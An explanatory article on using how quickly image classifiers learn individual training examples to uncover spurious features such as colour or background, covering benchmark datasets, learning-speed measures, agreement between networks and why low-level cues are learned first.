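# Using the learning speed of training examples to find spurious features in image datasets

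## What are spurious features and learning speed?

The learning speed of a training example is how early in training a neural network comes to classify that example correctly or confidently. A network classifies some images correctly after a single pass over the data and others only after dozens of passes. Researchers study this difference because it can expose a bias in a dataset. If most pictures of a class share an irrelevant property, such as a colour or a background, a network often learns that property first. It then learns the pictures that have the property early and those that lack it late, so a record of training may reveal the bias even when nobody has labelled it. The inference is loose, since a network also learns many images quickly because they are clear, typical members of their class.

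### Training an image classifier

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. The classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which compute these probabilities through many simple arithmetic steps that depend on a large number of adjustable values called weights. Training requires images whose correct class, the label, is already given. The training program runs a small batch of images through the network and computes a loss, a number that is close to zero when the network gives the correct class a probability near one and grows as that probability falls. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next batch. This procedure is called gradient descent, and one full pass over the dataset is an epoch. Training often lasts tens or hundreds of epochs.

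The network is usually trained to minimise its average loss over all the training images, which is called empirical risk minimisation. It can use any property of the images that lowers this loss, even one the developers did not intend. Developers then measure accuracy on a test set of images not used in training. If these images come from the same source as the training images, they usually share the same quirks, so a high score is weak evidence that the network has learned the intended property.

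Recording learning speed takes little extra work. At the end of each epoch, the program stores the network's prediction for every training image. These predictions show when the network began to classify each image correctly and whether it continued to do so. There are several ways to calculate learning speed from them.

### Core features, spurious features and low-level cues

Coloured handwritten digits are the simplest example. MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) added a colour bias to it in *Learning Not to Learn*. They assigned a mean colour to each digit and tinted each training image with a random shade close to its digit's colour. For each test image, they picked one of the ten mean colours at random. If the 3s are red in the training set, redness predicts "3" about as well as the shape does there, but it doesn't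 help predict the digit in the test set.

The shape of the digit is a core feature, a property that makes an image belong to its class and still predicts the class in new settings. The colour is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task and may not predict it elsewhere. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli et al., 2023) defines a spurious feature probabilistically, as one that correlates with the label in the training distribution but is independent of it in the test distribution. A cue is any property, core or spurious, that a classifier can use to predict the label.

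A spurious correlation is real in the training data. Red is correlated with the digit 3 in the training set, so a classifier that uses colour will do well as long as that correlation holds. Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the task. If the task were to sort the same images by ink colour, colour would be the core feature and the digit would be the spurious one.

Colour is also a low-level cue, one that a program can compute from pixel values without recognising any object. Mean brightness and contrast are others. Kim and colleagues built an example around brightness too, by sorting photographs of pets so that one training set of 10,047 images held only bright dogs and dark cats. A low-level cue can be relevant to the task rather than spurious. For example, colour is most of what matters in telling blond hair from dark hair. A spurious feature can also be complicated, such as a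 forest in the background, although a forest and a lake will usually differ in average colour as well.

### How 95% accuracy can hide a failure

In most biased datasets, the spurious feature predicts the right label for nearly all of the images and the wrong label for a few. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) introduced the terms "bias-aligned" for images that a rule using only the spurious feature would classify correctly, and "bias-conflicting" for images that the rule would get wrong. If most 3s are red and most 7s are green, a red 3 is bias-aligned and a green 3 is bias-conflicting, because its colour predicts a 7.

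Take 1,000 images of each of these two digits, with 95% of each in the usual colour, and a classifier that has picked up colour and nothing else:

| Group | Type | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 3s | Bias-aligned | 950 | 950 | 100% |
| Green 3s | Bias-conflicting | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| Green 7s | Bias-aligned | 950 | 950 | 100% |
| Red 7s | Bias-conflicting | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| All | | 2,000 | 1,900 | 95% |

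This classifier cannot tell a 3 from a 7, but its overall accuracy is 95%. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of class and spurious feature, reveals this failure because it is 0% here. Computing it requires already knowing what the spurious feature is and having it labelled in the test images.

Real networks often do better than this hypothetical one. When Nam and colleagues trained an ordinary network on coloured digits of which 95% were bias-aligned, it still classified 75.2% of bias-conflicting test images correctly, so it had learned a good deal about shape. With 99.5% aligned, the figure fell to 28.2%. However, *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) used a version with five classes of two digits each, again 99.5% aligned, and ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of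 0.0%. Average test accuracy was 20.1%, about what guessing among five classes would give.

### The datasets that recur

Six image datasets appear repeatedly in this research. In three of them, the experimenters know the bias because they built it in or have labels for it.

Coloured MNIST, the tinted digit set, has versions with two, five or ten classes. In the two-class version, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), every digit is red or green and a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. Shape can therefore predict the label at most 75% of the time. Colour predicts it better, so a learner that simply minimises training error can reduce that error by using colour.

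Waterbirds consists of bird photographs that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut out and pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set 95% of the birds of each class appear on the matching background, water or land, while in the test set each class is split evenly between the two. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, gives the size of each group in the training set and the test accuracy after ordinary training, from a single run:

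| Group | Training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.7% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 77.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 57.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 93.6% |

Weighted by the training counts, these four accuracies average about 97%. Sagawa and colleagues, who weight the average the same way, reported 97.3% overall and 60.0% for the worst group. The two sets of results agree closely, and both show the same pattern as the made-up table of 3s and 7s, but less extremely.

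CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. Sagawa and colleagues use hair colour, blond or dark, as the label and gender as the spurious feature. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, an imbalance that comes from the original photographs rather than from image editing. An ordinary network reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on its worst group.

The other three are general-purpose collections with no planted bias. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Pascal VOC is a public set of annotated images used in yearly contests in recognising and locating objects. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues review the 2008–2012 contests in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*. ImageNet contains more than 14 million labelled images, of which researchers mostly use a selection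 covering 1,000 classes. Spurious features occur in such collections too. Yang and colleagues found that a network trained on a subset of ImageNet had learned to associate green leaves with the class "insect".

### What a network learns first

Interest in learning order goes back to the finding that networks can fit a dataset whose labels are pure noise, which raised the suspicion that they also memorise real data. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found that on real data networks first fit simple patterns shared by many examples and memorise the exceptions later. The tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to fit simple patterns before complex ones is now called simplicity bias. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that as the training set grows, learners move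 from simple spurious shortcuts to more complex features once the gain in accuracy outweighs the added complexity.

If the spurious feature is the simpler pattern, a network should learn the bias-aligned examples before the bias-conflicting ones. Nam and colleagues observed this on coloured digits. The loss on bias-aligned images dropped quickly to near zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting images rose at first and began to fall only when the bias-aligned loss was almost zero. The early rise makes sense, since the more strongly a network associates red with "3", the more confidently it misclassifies a red 7. When they chose a bias that was harder to learn than the task itself, the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable, so the signal depends on which feature is easier to learn.

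Waterbirds gives an idea of how large the effect can be. After one epoch, the network of Sagawa and colleagues classified 86.2% of its training images correctly, but only 7.1% of those in the worst group. After the full 300 epochs, it classified every training image correctly, but its test accuracy on the worst group was still only 60.0%. The record of training is worth keeping because the finished network's training accuracy doesn't reveal this problem.

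For methods that rely on early training, it can be hard to choose the epoch at which to examine the network. Kumar points out that researchers usually choose it using images whose groups they already know, although the methods were supposed to work without that information. He proposes examining the network after training instead. Blurring the Waterbirds training images changed the trained network's prediction for about 70% of the conflicting images and fewer than 8% of the aligned ones. The difference between the groups may therefore persist after early training in another form, though one run on one dataset is weak evidence.

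Learning speed can also be a misleading measure of how hard an object is to recognise. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) analyse an idealised two-class network in which the spurious feature is strong and common enough to outweigh the core feature. For some time at the start of training, the expected loss is below log 2 (about 0.69) on every aligned example and above it on every conflicting example, where log 2 is the loss of a network that gives both classes equal probability. This holds however clearly the core feature shows. A sharp, well-lit photo of a duck in front of a forest can therefore count as a harder example than a poor photo of a duck on a lake.

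An example that is learned quickly does not necessarily contain a spurious feature. Arpit and colleagues trained a small network for one epoch from 100 different random starting points, on ordinary data with no added bias. Many examples were classified correctly nearly every time. They conjecture that these examples fit simple patterns that the network reliably learns within the first epoch, and such a pattern may well be the one that defines the class. A neatly written 3, for example, can be learned quickly because it looks like most other 3s. In a dataset of coloured digits where most 3s are red, a neat red 3 may be learned quickly because of its shape, its colour or both, and its speed alone does not show which. Slow examples are also ambiguous, since a 3 that is learned late may be green, badly written or mislabelled. It is therefore more useful to compare many fast and many slow images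 of the same class. If the fast 3s are nearly all red and the slow ones come in every other colour, colour may be a spurious feature. If the two groups differ only in handwriting, there is much less reason to suspect colour.

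## How is an example's learning speed measured, and do networks agree on it?

Comparing the fast and slow images of a class requires a measure of how quickly the network learns each image. The simplest measures use the network's outputs, recorded at the end of each of the T training epochs. For a given image, let p(t) be the probability that the network gives to the correct label after epoch t, and let c(t) be 1 if its prediction is correct and 0 otherwise.

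### Measures computed from the training record

Take three images from a two-class problem, in which a prediction is correct when p(t) is above 0.5. Over five epochs, p(t) is 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.95 for image A, and 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 for image B. Image C wavers, with 0.3, 0.6, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Five common measures give these results:

| Measure | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
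| First epoch classified correctly | smallest t with c(t) = 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Epoch learned for good | smallest t with c(s) = 1 for every s ≥ t | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Cumulative accuracy | [c(1) + … + c(T)] / T | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Mean probability of the correct label | [p(1) + … + p(T)] / T | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Forgetting events | number of t with c(t−1) = 1 and c(t) = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Image A is fast on every measure, but the measures disagree about B and C. C looks nearly as fast as A when measured by the first correct epoch, although the network gets C wrong again one epoch later. An image can also look fast on this measure by luck, since a network that has learned nothing still gets about half the images right in a two-class problem. The epoch learned for good avoids that problem, but a single late error can make a fast image look slow.

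The two averages are less sensitive to single epochs. The mean probability also separates two images that the network classifies correctly throughout training, if it assigns the correct class a much higher probability for one than for the other. Both averages depend on how long training lasts. An image learned at epoch 1 and one learned at epoch 4 would have cumulative accuracies of 1.0 and 0.4 over 5 epochs, but 1.00 and 0.97 over 100. For this reason, researchers mostly use the ranking of the images, called the learning order, instead of the raw values.

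A count of forgetting events measures stability more than learning speed. Images A and B both have a count of zero, even though the network learned B three epochs later than A. An image that the network never learns also has a count of zero.

### Prediction depth

A different approach looks inside the finished network. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, introduced prediction depth, the earliest layer from which the predicted class no longer changes. A network processes an image through a sequence of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. To find the depth for one image:

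1. Run all the training images through the network and store their lists of numbers at a series of layers, including the raw input and the final output.
2. At each of these layers, find the 30 training images whose lists are closest to that of the image in question, and take the most common class among them.
3. Find the earliest layer from which this vote, there and at every later layer, matches the network's final prediction.

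If the votes at layers 0 to 4 are 7, 7, 3, 3 and 3 and the network's answer is 3, the prediction depth is 2. If every vote is 3, the depth is 0.

Baldock and colleagues compared this depth with the training iteration after which an image's predicted class no longer changed. They trained 250 networks on each of four datasets, holding out a random tenth of the images each time. For held-out images, the correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.70 (CIFAR-10) to 0.83 (CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes). Images whose predicted class stops changing early in training therefore tend to be ones whose class is determined in the network's early layers.

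Both quantities refer to the network's final prediction, which may be wrong. For example, the network tended to mistake birds in flight against a blue background for aeroplanes. When such images were held out of training, the early layers already gave a clear answer, which was nearly always wrong. When the same images were in the training set, the network connected them with other birds only in its late layers. A low prediction depth on a held-out image can therefore reflect a misleading background as easily as a clear object.

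### The C-score and its cheap substitutes

An image may be easy because the rest of the dataset supports it. The consistency score, or C-score, measures this support directly, as the chance that a network classifies an image correctly without having trained on it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, defined it for an image x with label y as

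C(x, y) = average over n of P(a network trained on n random images, not including x, predicts y for x)

Averaging over training-set sizes matters because a single size can be uninformative. Almost every held-out image is hard when there are very few training images, and most are easy when there are very many. Networks classify an image with a high C-score correctly even after training on little data, usually because many other images of its class resemble it.

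Computing this exactly is infeasible. Training 1,000 networks at every possible training-set size for each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 would take more than two trillion networks. Jiang and colleagues instead tried only nine sizes, from 10% to 90% of the training set, and tested each network on all the images it had not trained on. They still trained 2,000 networks per size, or 18,000 for the dataset. At the 90% size, only about 200 of the 2,000 networks can be tested on any given image. For ImageNet, limited compute kept them to one size, 70%, again with 2,000 networks.

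They therefore looked for a measure they could compute from a single training run. The best was the network's probability for the correct label, averaged from the start of training to the current epoch. On CIFAR-10 its rank correlation with the C-score peaked at about 0.9, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Forgetting events did slightly worse and took more epochs to reach their highest correlation, because a network can forget an image only after learning it. Scores based on the distance between images' raw pixels correlated only weakly with the C-score, at about 0.15 at most.

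The C-score concerns images held out of training, while learning speed concerns images the network trains on, so the result for learning speed is not trivial. A network sees a training image's label in every epoch and can memorise it. It could in principle learn an odd image quickly, yet misclassify it if it had been left out of training. Jiang and colleagues suggest that gradient descent makes this rare. When many images share a pattern, each one shifts the weights in a similar direction, so the network learns them all sooner than an odd image that shares little with the others.

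This explanation applies equally to spurious and core features. In a training set where most 3s are red, a held-out red 3 resembles hundreds of other red 3s, so it can have a high C-score because of its colour.

The training method also affects the gap in learning speed between fast and slow images. Jiang and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into groups by C-score and tracked each group's accuracy during training. With ordinary gradient descent, the network barely learned the lowest-scoring group while the steps were still large. With Adam, a variant that adjusts the step size for each weight, the groups improved at a more similar pace. An audit that relies on this gap may therefore separate fast and slow images less clearly when the network was trained with Adam.

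### A shared order

The order in which networks learn examples would reveal little about the data if it changed completely each time training was repeated. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, tested this by training many copies of the same architecture (the same arrangement of layers) from different random starting weights. For each image and epoch, they recorded the share of copies that classified the image correctly. They call the average of this share over epochs the accessibility score, which is the cumulative accuracy averaged over networks.

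They trained 27 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used architecture, on ImageNet. From the first few epochs on, for most images, either nearly all the copies were right or nearly all were wrong. As training went on, images moved from the second group to the first. If each copy had learned the images in its own order, then at 50% accuracy about half of the copies would have been right on most images. The accessibility scores of two separate sets of 13 copies had a correlation of 0.99.

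Other architectures also learned the images in a similar order. The correlation with ResNet-50 was 0.97 for DenseNet and 0.87 for AlexNet, an older network that misclassified 45% of images, compared with 24% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then learned others. All three are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image.

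In *When Deep Classifiers Agree*, Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues (2021) used a stricter measure. They trained five networks at a time and, at each epoch, divided the number of images that all five classified correctly by the number that at least one classified correctly.

Accurate networks must agree on some images, so Pliushch and colleagues calculated a lower bound on agreement, which is 1 minus the sum of the networks' error rates, or 0 if the errors add up to more than 1. Five networks that are each 80% accurate could make their mistakes on entirely different images, leaving none that all five get right, so the bound is 0. At 90% accuracy it is 50%. Chance would produce more agreement than this minimum. If the five networks made their mistakes independently, the expected agreement would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%, at 80% accuracy and 0.9⁵, or about 59%, at 90%. Pliushch and colleagues also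 calculated the agreement expected by chance, and found that real agreement was higher than both this and the lower bound.

On CIFAR-10 they also compared four architectures, from LeNet5, a small early network, to DenseNet121. Agreement across architectures was similar to agreement among copies of one architecture. They concluded that the order in which networks learn examples depends mainly on the dataset, then looked for image statistics that might explain it.

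The order depends on the type of model as well as the images. Hacohen and colleagues also trained AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers and uses no neural network, on CIFAR-10, and its learning order had a correlation of only 0.35 with that of a convolutional network. They also made artificial datasets on which copies of the same network learned the examples in different orders. One contained striped patches that differed in colour and orientation, and another contained points from two overlapping clouds. A shared order seems to need both a neural network and data in which some examples are easier for the network to learn than others.

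An image's difficulty also depends on the other images in the training set. Raymond-Sáez, Hurtado and Soto (2022), in *A Study on the Predictability of Sample Learning Consistency*, trained networks to predict C-scores from the image alone. On held-out CIFAR-100 images, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was between 0.30 and 0.44. When they applied the same networks to CIFAR-10, it fell to between 0.10 and 0.23. They suspect that much of the remaining variation in C-scores depends on whether similar images have the same label. This would fit the coloured digits, where a red 3 would be easy to learn if the other 3s in the training set were red and hard if they were green.

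### The dispute over random labels

Training networks on random labels can separate the effect of the images on learning order from the effect of the task. If the networks still share a learning order, it must come at least partly from the images.

Hacohen and colleagues trained 100 networks on small-mammal photographs with shuffled labels. The networks eventually memorised every label, but each in its own order. At any epoch, the share of networks that had learned a given image clustered around the average accuracy, roughly as expected if the networks were learning independently.

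Pliushch and colleagues reported the opposite for DenseNet121 on CIFAR-10. Agreement grew more slowly with random labels than with real ones, but it was still clearly present once accuracy began to rise. They infer that networks first learn the structure of the images, and that this doesn't require the labels.

The two experiments used different images, networks and measures of agreement, so they cannot show which factor is responsible. Pliushch and colleagues also lowered the starting learning rate, which sets the size of the weight changes, from 0.1 to 0.001 for this test so that training would finish sooner. Smaller steps may let the structure of the images influence the order more, though neither group tested this. Agreement above the lower bound would not settle the question either, since five independent networks would also exceed it.

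If the order in which networks learn images depends partly on the images alone, the images they learn first in a class may share a property that does not help to predict the label. An auditor who notices that these images are all bright would still have to check whether brightness differs between the classes before treating it as a spurious feature.

### Noise and differences between architectures

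Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019) found that different architectures learned images in different orders, so they rejected learning order as a measure of how typical an image is. *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* compares five other measures, partly by asking people, and mentions the rejected one in a footnote, without giving figures or naming the architectures.

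By contrast, the C-scores of Jiang and colleagues agreed closely between architectures. On CIFAR-10, scores from an Inception network had rank correlations above 0.91 with those from ResNet-18, VGG-11 and VGG-16. This result is not directly comparable with that of Carlini and colleagues, because the C-score measures held-out accuracy averaged over thousands of networks, whereas they sorted images by when a network learned them. All four architectures are also convolutional, and for prediction depth, Baldock and colleagues found closer agreement between two convolutional networks than between a convolutional network and a plain one without filters.

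Noise probably causes much of the conflict. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained a small ResNet 40 times on CIFAR-10 and calculated a range of difficulty scores, including mean accuracy, forgetting events and the epoch at which the network learned an image for good. Even when they averaged scores over five runs, an image's rank typically differed between two sets of runs by 3% to 10% of the ranking, depending on the score, which is 1,500 to 5,000 places out of 50,000. When they split the dataset into an easy half and a hard half, 5% to 20% of the images changed halves. For most scores, harder images varied more from run to run than easy ones.

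Apart from noise, the scores largely measured the same thing. A single shared component accounted for about 85% of the variation in the averaged scores. An auditor's choice of measure therefore matters less than the number of runs used to compute it.

In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) estimate the reliability of scores from a single training run, meaning the share of the differences between images' scores that would reappear if training were repeated with a new random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. They used eight seeds on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The size of the prediction error at epoch 10, which is close to a measure of learning speed, had a reliability of only 0.55 to 0.58. A score for how much the probability of the correct label fluctuates between epochs reached 0.79 to 0.84. It probably benefits from using many epochs instead of one.

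Averaging scores over K runs raises their reliability from r to Kr / [1 + (K − 1)r]. Five runs would raise a reliability of 0.58 to about 0.87, and one of 0.84 to about 0.96. Comparing two scores from the same run is a poor substitute for repeating the run, because both scores contain that run's noise. Li and Ni found a correlation of 0.28 between the errors of their two scores.

Architecture still affects the scores after the noise is averaged out. Kwok and colleagues found statistically significant differences in score for many images, especially between ResNet and VGG. For most types of score, the values for eight well-chosen images were enough to tell which of these two architectures had produced them. This is compatible with the high correlations in other studies, because even a correlation of 0.87, as between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, leaves about a quarter of the variation in one set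 of scores unexplained by the other. Individual images can therefore still have quite different scores.

This noise is another reason for an audit to compare groups of images rather than single images. An image would have to cross at least 80% of the ranking to move from the fastest tenth of the dataset to the slowest.

### Vision transformers and pretrained networks

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks trained from scratch. Many developers now start with a network already trained on a large collection such as ImageNet and fine-tune it, or train it further, on their own images. Many classifiers also use vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them at every layer.

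Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, studied both changes. They fine-tuned a convolutional network, ResNet-18, and a vision transformer, DeiT-Small, on retinal scans and on photographs of 200 bird species. Each network had ten runs on the same training images. The rank correlation between runs for the first epoch classified correctly was:

| Network | Retinal scans | Birds |
|---|---|---|
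| ResNet-18 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| DeiT-Small | 0.72 | 0.56 |

The order therefore persists under fine-tuning, but only moderately. These figures compare single runs, so they are not directly comparable to the 0.99 that Hacohen and colleagues obtained from averages of 13 networks. A pretrained network also learns most images within a few epochs of fine-tuning, so many images tie and there is less of an order to measure.

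To compare the two architectures, Daga and Ramu used a decay constant, which is meant to describe how fast a network loses an image after first getting it right. The constants from two runs of the same architecture had correlations of 0.37 to 0.59, while those from a ResNet and a DeiT had correlations of 0.30 on the scans and 0.19 on the birds. The gap remained when they cut all runs to the same number of epochs. However, the decay curve fitted the records badly. The constant mostly separated images that a network forgot at least once from those it never forgot, so it is better evidence about forgetting than about learning speed.

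The overlap was larger among the images with the highest decay constants. If two networks each picked a tenth of the images at random, about 5% of all the images picked would be on both lists. When each list was instead the tenth with the highest constants, the shared portion was 29% for the scans and 14% for the birds. A cue that slows the learning of a group of images in one architecture may therefore have the same effect in the other, but an auditor studying a transformer should still train one.

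An earlier version of the same study wrongly concluded that forgetting was not reproducible, because it matched images across runs by their position in the list. Each run had shuffled and split the images differently, so the comparison was between unrelated images and gave correlations of 0.002 to 0.137. Matching the same records by file name gave correlations of 0.35 to 0.53.

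## Why do networks often learn colour and brightness before shape?

A network tends to learn a cue early when the cue accounts for much of the variation between images and predicts most of their labels. Colour and brightness often do both, because they affect many pixels at once. A two-input model shows the same effect and is small enough to solve exactly.

### A worked example with two inputs

Suppose that half of the images have the label +1 and half have −1, and that the model receives two numbers for each image, one for colour and one for shape. The colour input is either 2 or −2, and its sign matches the label for 95% of images. The shape input is 0.5 times the label, so it is weaker than the colour input, but its sign matches the label for every image. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and predicts the class from the sign of the sum.

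Both weights start at zero and follow gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The loss is half the average squared difference between output and label. Let C be 2 times the colour weight and S be 0.5 times the shape weight, so that C and S are the sizes of the two cues' contributions to the output. They change as follows:

dC/dt = 4 × (0.9 − C − 0.9S)

dS/dt = 0.25 × (1 − 0.9C − S)

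The factors 4 and 0.25 are the squares of the input sizes. The sizes are squared because a larger input produces a larger gradient for its weight and also makes each unit of that weight change the output more. The 0.9 is the correlation between colour and label, 0.95 − 0.05. At the start, C and S are both zero, so colour's contribution grows at 3.6 per unit of time and shape's at 0.25.

For a bias-aligned example, the two cues add up, so the output favours the correct label with strength C + S. For a bias-conflicting example, they oppose each other, so the strength is S − C, and the prediction is wrong when this value is negative.

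| Time | Colour, C | Shape, S | Aligned, C + S | Conflicting, S − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 | −0.72 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.93 | −0.45 |
| 13.2 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The model classifies aligned examples correctly as soon as training begins, but gets conflicting examples wrong until about time 13. It eventually uses shape alone, because only shape fits every example.

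Learning colour also slows the learning of shape. Once the model nearly fits the aligned examples, little error remains to increase the shape weight, and its growth rate drops from 0.25 to 0.04 by time 1. S reaches 0.5 at time 14.2, compared with 2.8 without the colour input.

The delay comes from the size of the colour input. If colour also had size 0.5, the model would classify both groups correctly from the start, since shape is the more reliable cue. The delay also depends on how rare the conflicting examples are. With 99.5% of examples aligned instead of 95%, the model misclassifies the conflicting ones until about time 134, so stopping training at time 100 would produce a classifier that relies on colour.

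This toy model makes shape easier to learn than it is for a real network, which receives pixels and has to construct any measure of shape from them.

### Directions of large variation

The same calculation works for thousands of pixels if they are first combined into principal components. The first principal component is the direction in which the images vary most, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. In the two-input example, the variances along the two components are 4.20 and 0.045, and the first component is mostly colour. The error shrinks in proportion to e^(−4.20t) along the first component and e^(−0.045t) along the second, so colour is near its peak by time 1, while the correction takes dozens of time units.

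Hacohen and Weinshall (2021), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, proved a version of this for deep linear networks. These have several layers but no nonlinear step between them, so the output is still a weighted sum of the pixels. If the layers are wide and the steps small, then early in training the weight on component j after t steps is approximately

λⱼᵗ × (starting weight) + (1 − λⱼᵗ) × (best weight), with λⱼ = 1 − μdⱼL

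Here μ is the step size, L is the number of layers and dⱼ is the amount of variation along the component. More variation makes λⱼ smaller, so the weight approaches its best value sooner. The labels determine the best weight but don't affect λⱼ. Speed therefore depends on the images alone, which is one reason networks might learn in partly the same order even when their labels are random.

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so the largest components tend to be broad patterns such as overall brightness. Fine outlines are spread over many small components.

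The theorem covers linear networks, but Hacohen and Weinshall also found signs of the same bias in ordinary convolutional ones. The two kinds of network learned examples in similar orders, with a correlation of 0.85. For pictures of cats and dogs, they counted the principal components a linear classifier needed to classify each picture correctly. This count had a correlation of −0.93 with the accessibility score, so the convolutional networks tended to learn the pictures that needed few components first. They also reduced the test images to their leading principal components. Accuracy on images with one or ten components peaked after a few epochs and then fell, while accuracy on images with 100 or 1,000 kept rising.

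To check whether the components cause the shared order, they whitened CIFAR-10, rescaling the images so that they vary equally in every direction. Networks trained on the whitened images agreed less about the order, but still agreed somewhat. Variation in the raw pixels therefore explains only part of the order, and its influence is strongest early in training.

### Averages before arrangements

Another explanation is based on how many pixels must be considered together to detect a cue. The mean colour and brightness of an image are averages of single pixel values, so they are first-order statistics. Contrast depends on squared pixel values, so it is a second-order statistic, like the correlation between two pixels. Detecting whether a curve closes into a loop or a beak joins a head usually requires higher-order statistics, because these features depend on the arrangement of many pixels.

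Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, illustrate the difference with MNIST digits converted to pure black and white. For each digit, they plotted how often two pixels a given distance apart are both white, then did the same for groups of three pixels. The three-pixel plots separated the digits noticeably better.

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) conjectured in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* that networks use these statistics in ascending order during training. They first worked this out for a perceptron, a single artificial neuron, trained to separate points in two rectangles. Its decision boundary is always a straight line, but the line turns during training. At first, its direction depends only on the difference between the two class means. It then also depends on the spread of each class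 and the correlations between inputs, and finally on fourth-order statistics, which bring it close to the best possible line. The model becomes more accurate without becoming more complicated because it uses more of the structure in the data.

Refinetti and colleagues could not derive the stages of learning for deep networks, so they made imitations of CIFAR-10. The crudest consisted of random images with the correct mean and covariance for each class (the covariance records how pairs of pixels vary together) but no other structure. These images look like coloured noise to a person. The researchers used two image-generating models to make the more realistic imitations. They then trained a ResNet-18 on each imitation and another on the real images, all from the same starting weights, and tested every network on real images.

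The network trained on noise was as accurate as the one trained on real photographs for about the first 50 steps. In those steps, the network trained on photographs had apparently gained nothing from any structure beyond means and covariances. Networks trained on the more realistic imitations matched its accuracy for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. The pattern also held for a vision transformer and for a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet, although the pretrained network went through the stages faster.

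With 128 images per step, 50 steps cover only about an eighth of an epoch on CIFAR-10. A training record that begins at the end of the first epoch may therefore miss the period when low-level cues matter most. Saving predictions several times during the first epoch would reduce this risk and take little extra computation.

Equal accuracy is indirect evidence, since two networks can be right equally often for different reasons. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, ran a more direct test by training networks on real images and editing the test images. To turn the statistics of aeroplanes into those of birds, for example, they took an aeroplane picture and:

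1. subtracted the average aeroplane image;
2. multiplied the result by a matrix that converts the covariance of aeroplanes into that of birds;
3. added the average bird image.

This edit changes the pictures less, on average, than any other edit that gives the aeroplanes the mean and covariance of birds. A milder edit adjusted only the distribution of values at each pixel. In a photograph of a Pekinese dog on grass, with goldfish as the target class, it made the fur reddish and the grass slightly darker, but the picture still plainly showed a dog.

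A network that ignored such edits would assign almost none of the edited pictures to the target class, and one that guessed among the ten classes of CIFAR-10 would assign 10% of them to it. Every architecture that Belrose and colleagues tested went well above 10% early in training. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, exceeded 40% after about 1,000 steps with the edit that changed both mean and covariance. Later in training the figure fell again, often to below 10%. Even at the peak, more than half of the edited pictures were not classified as the target, so the networks were already using other information too.

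The division into low-order colour and high-order shape is less clear for digits. MNIST digits are centred, so the average of all the 3s looks like a 3. Belrose and colleagues generated artificial digits using only the mean and covariance of each class, keeping pixel values within the permitted range, and the results were clearly recognisable. The same method on CIFAR-10 produced images that looked nothing like their classes. So in coloured MNIST, networks probably learn colour first because it is a large signal, as in the two-input example, and not because shape requires higher-order statistics. In photographs, where objects vary in position and pose, both explanations can apply.

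### Amplitude before phase

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradients to fine ripples. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its crests lie. Overall brightness is the amplitude of the zero-frequency wave, and contrast depends on the combined amplitudes of all the others. Edges depend on phase because they appear where the crests of many waves line up.

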